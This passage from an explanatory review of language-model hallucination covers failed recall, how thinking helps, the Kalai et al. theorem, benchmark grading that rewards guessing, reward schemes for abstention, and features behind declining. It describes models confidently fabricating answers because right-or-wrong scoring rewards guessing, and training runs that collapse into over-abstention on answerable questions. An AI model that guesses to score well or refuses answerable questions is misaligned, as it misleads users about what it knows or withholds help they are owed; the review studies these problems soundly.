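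That is a modest preference. If a model always preferred the right start when it recognised it and otherwise picked at random, these figures would mean it recognised the right start in only a fifth to a third of cases. A good part of the improvement may therefore have come from the hint, at least on these harder questions. Recognising the right start was also not enough to find it. When the researchers let Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it gained little, because it usually continued its own wrong start even more confidently.

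Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer inside the network. They took activations from the middle layers of eight open models and applied each model's own final step to see which tokens the activations favoured. In 23% to 42% of the failures, the first token of the right answer scored higher than the first tokens of other answers of the same kind. A trained probe found the right answer in 27% to 31% of the failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. But the methods often disagreed about which failures contained the answer.

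The researchers then raised the right token's final score to the level typical of the model's successful answers. As expected, this made the model begin with the right token in 83% to 92% of the failures, but it gave a correct full answer in only 31% to 38%. The edit worked no better when the right token had been readable in the middle layers, so finding an answer there doesn't mean the model was close to giving it.

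Ruscio and Thompson's most direct evidence comes from facts that a model got right with one prompt format and wrong with another. They found 18 to 45 such pairs for each model, with the question itself unchanged. Copying activations from the successful run into the failed one, before the last quarter of the layers, produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a different question. The fact was clearly available in these cases, much as a date in the question could bring out the name of a newer office-holder. Calderon and colleagues had found no overall effect of wording, but individual facts can switch between right and wrong without changing the average.

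Later training can also change which facts a model produces. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for its own occasional right answers made those answers reliable without teaching it new facts. The method works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer, so it wouldn't help with answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts.

Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model for a specialist field lowered its score on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The paper interprets this as a loss of recall rather than knowledge. That may be right, but the multiple-choice tests asked about different facts, so they can't show that the model still stored the quiz answers it stopped giving.

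### How thinking helps, and how it adds errors

Thinking can help a model answer a question like "Who was the bassist?", even though the question has no steps to work through. Among models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues' tests had found to be encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

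The models trained to think also gave the right answer more consistently across repeated attempts, which suggests that thinking does more than vary the answers so that the right one comes up more often by luck. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, got more questions right at least once but became less consistent.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two further explanations. One is that the extra tokens, whatever they contain, let the model do more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised its accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the easier EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped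 less. On the harder set, accuracy rose with more repetition up to about 2,000 tokens and then fell.

The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to find. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from such lists, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. It did considerably better than with meaningless text of the same length. Given the first nine kings of Nepal, for example, it named the tenth.

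Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, only slightly higher than repeating the sentence did, so most of the gain on a single attempt may come from the extra computation. The content of the thinking made more difference when the researchers counted a question as answered if any of up to 100 attempts was right.

But the recalled facts may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to more errors in both the thinking and the answer, which would explain part of the difference. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but still there.

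Choosing only attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the harder set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other set. Doing this in practice requires a way to check the facts, and a model that can search the web could often look up the answer directly.

### When the model knows the facts and still chooses wrongly

Sometimes a model can recall every fact it needs and still give the wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gave a model a description that fitted two similar scientists, added a detail that ruled one of them out, and asked it to choose between the two names. The paper also asked the model separately about the fact that excluded the wrong scientist and about whether the detail fitted the right one.

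Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its thinking setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little thinking, chose wrongly in 23.9% of the questions, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. Knowing the facts helped, since its error rate was 19% when it had answered both correctly and 40% otherwise. But across all the models, at most 5.5% of the errors came with wrong answers to both separate questions, so complete ignorance explains very few of them.

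More thinking reduced Claude's errors to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest errors, though its rate rose slightly with more thinking, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Its low rate calls for some caution because a Gemini model helped write the questions. When the researchers supplied both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the two scientists well enough when given the facts. Without the profiles, they often failed to recall the deciding fact while making the choice, even though a direct question would have produced it.

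## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model that can't produce the museum's founding year, either because the year is missing from its weights or because it fails to recall it, could still reply "I don't know". Often it makes up a year instead, or a director, as in museum answer (b). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

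"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains guessing in two steps. Pretraining leads a model to generate some false statements even if its training text contains none. Post-training could remove many of them by teaching the model to say it does not know, but the tests on which companies compete give no credit for that answer. The paper proves the first step as a theorem, while the claim about tests is an argument about incentives. Several groups have since run experiments that bear on that argument by changing what training rewards.

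### From generating statements to judging them

The theorem starts from the idea that generating true statements is in some sense harder than recognising them. It applies to a set of plausible statements, such as every sentence that assigns a birthday to a particular person. Some are valid (the set V) and the rest are errors (the set E). The theorem assumes that the training text follows a probability distribution, p, that contains only valid statements. The model has learned its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a statement in E.

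Now use the same model to sort valid statements from errors. Half the statements in this test come from p, and the other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. The rule is to accept a statement x if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that the rule gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

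err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof considers the rule's two possible mistakes separately.

- The rule may accept an error. Any given error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors fill half of it in equal shares. But the rule accepted this one only because the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The model therefore generates such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
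- The rule may reject a valid statement. Let B be all the statements at or below the threshold. These mistakes make up p(B)/2 of the test. The model generates statements from B with probability p̂(B), which differs from p(B) by an amount δ. Some of them are valid, but there are at most |V| of those, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for no more than |V|/|E|. The rest are errors, and their probability is at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|.

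Adding the two cases gives the formula.

For a single unknown birthday, the bound nearly equals the model's true error rate. Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, so the model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is just below that, the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. δ is zero because both distributions put all their probability on dates below the threshold. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

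A more general version of the theorem covers questions and answers and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. For questions with few possible wrong answers, such as true-or-false questions, the term |V|/|E| becomes too large for the formula to be useful. The paper proves a separate bound for multiple choice.

The proof does not depend on a model's architecture or on its predicting one token at a time. Anything that makes statements hard to classify also causes errors in generation, and one such cause is a model that is badly suited to the task. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out in its thinking and correctly counts one.

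### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The bound would be worthless if δ were usually large. Let A be the statements above the threshold. Then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

δ is the difference between how often the model generates statements that it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. If they make up 70% of the training distribution but 60% of the model's output, δ is 0.1. Having a low δ is a much weaker kind of calibration than the one described earlier, which requires a model's probabilities to match its success rate at every level. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

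Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), which is δ apart from its sign. In the example with 60% and 70%, the slope is −0.1, so raising s slightly above 1 would lower the loss. If the model is flexible enough to make this change, training should continue until δ is close to zero.

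OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model was well calibrated, but it was clearly less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards some outputs over others. The formula also implies that a base model that never made errors on unlearnable facts would have to be badly calibrated, and that ordinary pretraining could lower its loss by improving its calibration.

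### Facts that appear only once

A stranger's birthday can't be checked by rules, as a sum or a spelling can, so a model that has never seen the date can't tell it from any other. To estimate how many such gaps a model has, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper on species frequencies. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is then about 20%.

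The counterpart for a language model is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2/10 rather than 2/3, because N counts examples, not people. By Turing's reasoning, about a fifth of future birthday questions would concern people whose birthday the data doesn't contain.

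For those people, the model's weights can't depend on the right answer. One may as well imagine that chance picks the answer after training has finished. The classifier then does no better than a coin toss, so its expected error on these questions is one half, and the factor of 2 in the theorem turns this into one. With a probability of at least 99%, the result is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

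where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with N allows for bad luck in the sample of training examples.

For birthdays, |E| is 364. With 20% singletons, perfect calibration and a million training examples, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 8%. With a hundred million examples, the last term falls to 0.015 and the bound rises to about 18%. With a hundred thousand, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The paper's introduction leaves out the correction terms and gives a minimum error rate of 20% on birthday facts, which is the limit for very large N. The bound can't be much higher than that, because the paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

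### Which errors the theorem explains

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives an earlier version of the result, without questions or the option to say "I don't know". It applies to a model that generates statements unprompted, for example about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. If half of the statements of this kind in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it generates.

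The same reasoning doesn't explain made-up scholarly references, probably the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that a real article usually appears in many places, such as its author's website, other papers and several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, and there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. They suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. The S-shaped curve described earlier fits that suggestion, since larger models recalled references better.

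Both versions of the theorem assume that all the training text is true and that the world doesn't change. The theorem therefore explains the invented name in museum answer (b), but not the former director in (a) or the false founding year repeated from the web in (e). Falsehoods in the training text should only add more errors. The theorem also implies little about facts that appear twice or more, though models in the recall experiments missed many facts they had stored.

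The bound applies to calibrated base models, but people mostly use assistants that have gone through post-training. Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a system the theorem does not cover, a program that looks up questions in a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly.

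### A test on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how singletons, calibration and false statements are related. They first used bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before. They trained these models on 10,000 statements from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more than others to vary the share that appeared only once. Each model then generated 10,000 statements, and the researchers counted any combination missing from the full list of true facts as a hallucination.

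The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%, as the share of single facts rose from 0 to 100%. A perfectly calibrated model should have come close to 100% at the top end. But these models became less calibrated as that share rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the bound.

If the theorem is right, deliberately making a model worse calibrated allows it to hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns tested this by counting a few of the training statements twice, which made the model overconfident about them. Double-counting about 6% of the statements halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. When 28% of the facts appeared once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40% in T5-Small, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about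 the same. Two versions of GPT-2 improved only when the repetition came at the start of training, by just 8% to 10%, and got worse when it came at the end.

The results support the theorem's general picture, but the models tested were far smaller than current ones. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for its journal, so they scrutinized the test, but it isn't entirely independent of their work. The remedy reduces hallucination by making the model put more of its probability on statements it has seen often, but Miao and Kearns warn that the model may then bring up those repeated facts too readily. Still, their finding counts against removing every duplicate from training data, because facts that were repeated would then appear only once.

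### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a much broader conclusion with a different argument. They treat a language model as a computable function h that gives one output for every input string, and the truth as another computable function f, where f(s) is the only correct output for the string s. A model hallucinates if, however long it trains, h(s) differs from f(s) for at least one string s.

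Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in a class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define the true answer to each question so that it contradicts the model with the same number:

f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ).

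Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers of all the models up to number i, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The same argument applies to any single computable model, so each one gives wrong answers for some f.

The proof is valid, but this f was constructed only to contradict the models. Nothing suggests that facts about birthdays or museums behave like it. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that is the one correct output. A model that declined every question it couldn't answer would still hallucinate in this sense, which is not what most people mean by the word.

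Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, a model might fail on every question longer than a million words without any user noticing. They prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

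"Enough" training data here presumably means data that covers nearly every question people are likely to ask. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of language or of the truth, so a model may not be able to work out unseen answers from seen ones. For arbitrary facts, this means the unseen share must be very small, and the singleton rate estimates how far a real collection of text is from that. Suzuki and colleagues are right that diagonalisation can't explain the errors of real models, but their theorem doesn't show that those errors are easy to avoid.

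Kalai and Vempala caution against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, although their title sounds as sweeping as that of Xu and colleagues. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's blog post about the later paper, states more bluntly that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. That seems the right way to put it, but it does not explain why assistants so often fail to abstain when companies have had ample opportunity to train them to.

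### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability q of being right, guessing scores q points on average and abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues formally observe that abstaining is never optimal under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

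Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, so the second ranks higher even though it gave 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some false claims. The researchers therefore doubt that another specialised hallucination test would help much. A company that improved its score on that test by making its model more cautious would lose points on most other benchmarks.

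Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as "I don't know."

### Penalties that make abstaining worthwhile

Some school examinations deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in ordinary benchmarks and stating the rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a probability q of being right then has an expected score of

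q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if q is greater than t, so the model does best by answering then and abstaining otherwise. The table shows this for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

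The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile when confidence is above two thirds.

Researchers had penalised wrong answers before, but mostly without telling the model how large the penalty was. Stating the penalty matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone choosing a quiz question may accept a 50% chance of error, but a doctor checking a dose won't. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it is large and a bold model when it is small. A model that is told the penalty can do well at any penalty by adjusting how readily it answers, which the paper calls behavioural calibration.

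The scheme classes every reply as right, wrong or "I don't know". This leaves out other useful replies a person might give, such as "some time in autumn" or a question about which museum the user means. It also classes a long biography with one false date as simply wrong.

### What training does to abstention

Reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as benchmarks, but unlike benchmarks, it changes the model's weights. In a common set-up, the model generates several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers can therefore directly test whether models guess because scoring rewards it by changing the score for "I don't know".

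Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct solutions. They then gave the models unanswerable questions. In one, someone had erased a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the question gave the average of the rest but not where the list began. One of the trained models assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if necessary. After training, the models did so for at most 2% of the unanswerable mathematics problems in the researchers' own test set.

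Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. The share of unanswerable problems declined rose to between 73% and 90% for three of the models, but reached only 1% for the smallest, which has 1.5 billion weights. The three larger models also now declined 70% to 99% of factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by a few points, and by up to 10 on one small set.

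However, recognising that these questions are faulty is different from noticing that one doesn't know someone's birthday. Nearly all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards on ordinary factual questions. The two-way reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining, while the three-way reward gave 0 for abstaining. The table shows averages over four benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B without any supplied documents.

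| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Imitating right answers, or "I don't know" where the model never got it right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Under the two-way reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether. It got slightly more questions right than before and many more wrong. The three-way reward more than halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by about one percentage point. A model trained to imitate "I don't know" responses abstained nearly as often but got far fewer questions right, so the model trained with the three-way reward was better at choosing when to abstain. About 60% of the answers it gave were right,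 compared with 37% under the two-way reward.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for its group. Under the two-way reward, "I don't know" and a falsehood both score −1, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only these. If the group also contains a right answer, "I don't know" scores below average and becomes less likely. The two-way reward therefore never makes abstention more likely. The three-way reward scores "I don't know" above a falsehood, so abstention becomes more likely when the other answers in the group are false.

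That advantage can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs in which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominated early on. Abstaining scored higher in all of these groups, and the model soon abstained so often that the answers within a group no longer differed. Training relies on comparing those answers, so the model stopped learning. Wei and colleagues didn't see this collapse with the same three rewards, so it probably depends on how well the model can answer the training questions at the start of training.

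A reward with only two levels can also work, as long as it doesn't score abstention like an error. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a two-level reward that favoured expressions of uncertainty over wrong answers. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. It would otherwise have got most of these questions wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its original value. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, with the smallest losses in larger models.

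### Can one model follow any target?

A fixed penalty sets a single confidence threshold for answering. If a wrong answer scores −1, the threshold is always 50%. Kalai and colleagues' proposal requires a model that adjusts its caution to whatever target the question states. The first attempt to train such a model failed, because its error rate was about the same for every target.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses in a group are wrong answers and half are abstentions, the wrong answers end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards,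 so the model got almost no information about which target it was meant to follow.

He and colleagues left out the division. To keep very large penalties from dominating the training, they also gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets, which doesn't change whether answering or abstaining is the better choice. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, trained this way, rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. On hard mathematics problems, the first answers it replaced with abstentions were mostly wrong.

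Another approach makes the model state its confidence and leaves the threshold to the user. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one version of the reward is

y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. On average, the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. The formula comes from averaging the reward over many possible penalties, so the model doesn't have to train on each target separately.

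### Do incentives explain enough?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects OpenAI's explanation. It argues that hallucination comes from the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and that changing benchmarks or training objectives can't remove the cause. Its evidence comes from an earlier paper by the same group, in which a base model kept hallucinating after the researchers removed the incentives. It proposes an external system that checks claims before the model can make them.

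Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Kalai and colleagues' argument, because they use incentives only to explain why post-training leaves so many errors in place. Their theorem predicts that base models of any architecture will hallucinate even without grading.

The criticism is stronger as a claim about what incentives can achieve. When the models in Wei and colleagues' experiments had no documents, the three-way reward turned wrong answers into abstentions but added no right ones. With retrieved documents, the same training raised Llama's share of right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%, but added none for the other model tested, Qwen 2.5 7B. A reward may therefore help a model use a source, but it can't supply missing facts. Documents alone didn't reduce false answers, since before the training 54.1% of Llama's answers were wrong with documents and 53.1% without them. The reward cut these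 figures to 18.8% and 20.5% with no change to the architecture and no external checker, which is hard to reconcile with the view that training objectives have only superficial effects.

The incentive account is weakest in its claim that public benchmarks influence how commercial assistants are trained. Shi et al. and Wei et al. show that right-or-wrong rewards make models with up to 8 billion weights less likely to say they don't know. They don't show which rewards the leading companies use, or how much leaderboard scores influence that choice. Companies plausibly train for what the benchmarks measure, but nobody has measured how many of a commercial model's false answers come from this.

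Even a well-designed reward helps little if the model can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones. He and colleagues' results show this most clearly on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. Their 4-billion-weight model could answer only about 5% of these correctly when it had to answer them all. It lost fewer points than a model trained with ordinary rewards, but the accuracy of the answers it gave fell short of the stated target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for the ordinary model. A model with 30 billion weights did hardly better. Both had learned to be cautious when the target was high, but they still couldn't identify the few questions they could answer correctly.

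## What inside the model decides whether it answers or declines?

Rewarding a model for abstaining works only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't. Researchers have found that one such difference is whether the model recognises the name in the question. In at least one commercial model, the model declines by default, and a familiar name switches that default off. The model may therefore fabricate an answer if it recognises the name but lacks the fact the user wants.

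### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, which is easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the first. It has 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers traced how features strengthened or suppressed one another to produce the answer. They then checked their account by changing the matching activations in Claude itself.

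One test used the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation what sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name.

In the conversation, features for sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards the apology. Features that respond to conversations in general activate this group, so it is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed the group and the model answered "Basketball".

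The researchers tested this by raising or lowering groups of features.

| Question | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Raise "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Lower "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Raise "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
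| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Raise "known answer" features | Fabricates an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Lower "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

Claude made the Karpathy error without any intervention, crediting him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper by other people in his field. The "known answer" features were active for his name, though more weakly than for Jordan's. Recognising the name apparently suppressed the model's default of declining, and it then named a plausible paper for a deep learning researcher.

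Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such errors can occur when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit the Karpathy error, because the model had his field right. The problem seems to be that recognition applies to the person as a whole, while the user wants one particular fact. Similarly, a model might recognise a famous museum but lack its founding year.

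Changing these features can make the model answer or decline, but this doesn't show that they explain most of its behaviour. The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and raising the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

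### Familiar names in open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found related features in open models. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the other names.

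To find what distinguished the two groups, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many components, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. They scored each latent by its activity at the last token of the name:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

To find known-name latents, they reversed the subtraction. They then chose the latents with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name, so that the result would not be specific to films or cities. One chosen latent responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the other to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

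Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name latent. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights to stop the model from writing to the unknown-name direction. Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Gemma model showed similar but weaker effects.

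The change to the weights is better evidence of what the model normally does. In the other tests, the researchers added vectors about twice the size of the model's own activations, and vectors that large might cause a refusal through a mechanism the model seldom uses. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tests known-name and unknown-name directions in two models to distinguish directions that can steer a model from those it normally uses.

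The unknown-name latent may also interfere with recall. Some parts of the smaller Gemma model move facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These parts drew less on unknown names than on known ones, and strengthening the latent made them draw less on known names too.

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base model, but the same latents affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining teaches a model to recognise names and post-training connects this recognition to declining. It would also explain why Claude guessed "Pickleball" outside a conversation and declined inside one.

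The two studies differ on which signal has more effect. In Claude, raising the "known answer" features was enough to produce a fabrication, but raising the "unknown name" features didn't produce a refusal. In the smaller Gemma model, the unknown-name latent had by far the stronger effect. The studies used different models, features and steering strengths, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Only the Claude study provides direct evidence that declining is the default. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which extends the work to Polish, reports that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

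### Where familiarity stops helping

Both studies used short questions about named things and models that answered without reasoning first. Neither tested whether the mechanism works in long answers or after a web search. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between declining because of ambiguous questions, missing knowledge or safety concerns, and places the Claude finding under missing knowledge.

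A familiarity check probably misses many of the errors described in earlier sections. The model may recognise the museum and still name a former director as the current one or give a false founding year.

Models also differ in whether they decline at all. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and projects of varying obscurity. Some often replied "unknown", while others always wrote a confident-sounding biography, even if it described the wrong person. The replies alone don't show whether the second group fails to detect that a name is unfamiliar or detects it and answers anyway.

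### Comparing repeated answers

Familiarity depends on the question, but it is more useful to a user to know whether a particular answer is wrong. One approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this that ignores differences in wording, described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

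Their method groups answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy in its simplest form is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose a model answers the question about the museum's founding year ten times, and the right year is 1911.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 1911 every time, in ten different wordings | 0 |
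| 1911 five times, 1921 three times, 1908 twice | 1.03 |
| 1921 every time | 0 |

Entropy calculated from exact wording would be 2.30 in the first row, the highest possible for ten answers, even though all ten agree in meaning. Semantic entropy correctly gives 0 there and flags the second row. But it also gives 0 in the third row, where the model is consistently wrong.

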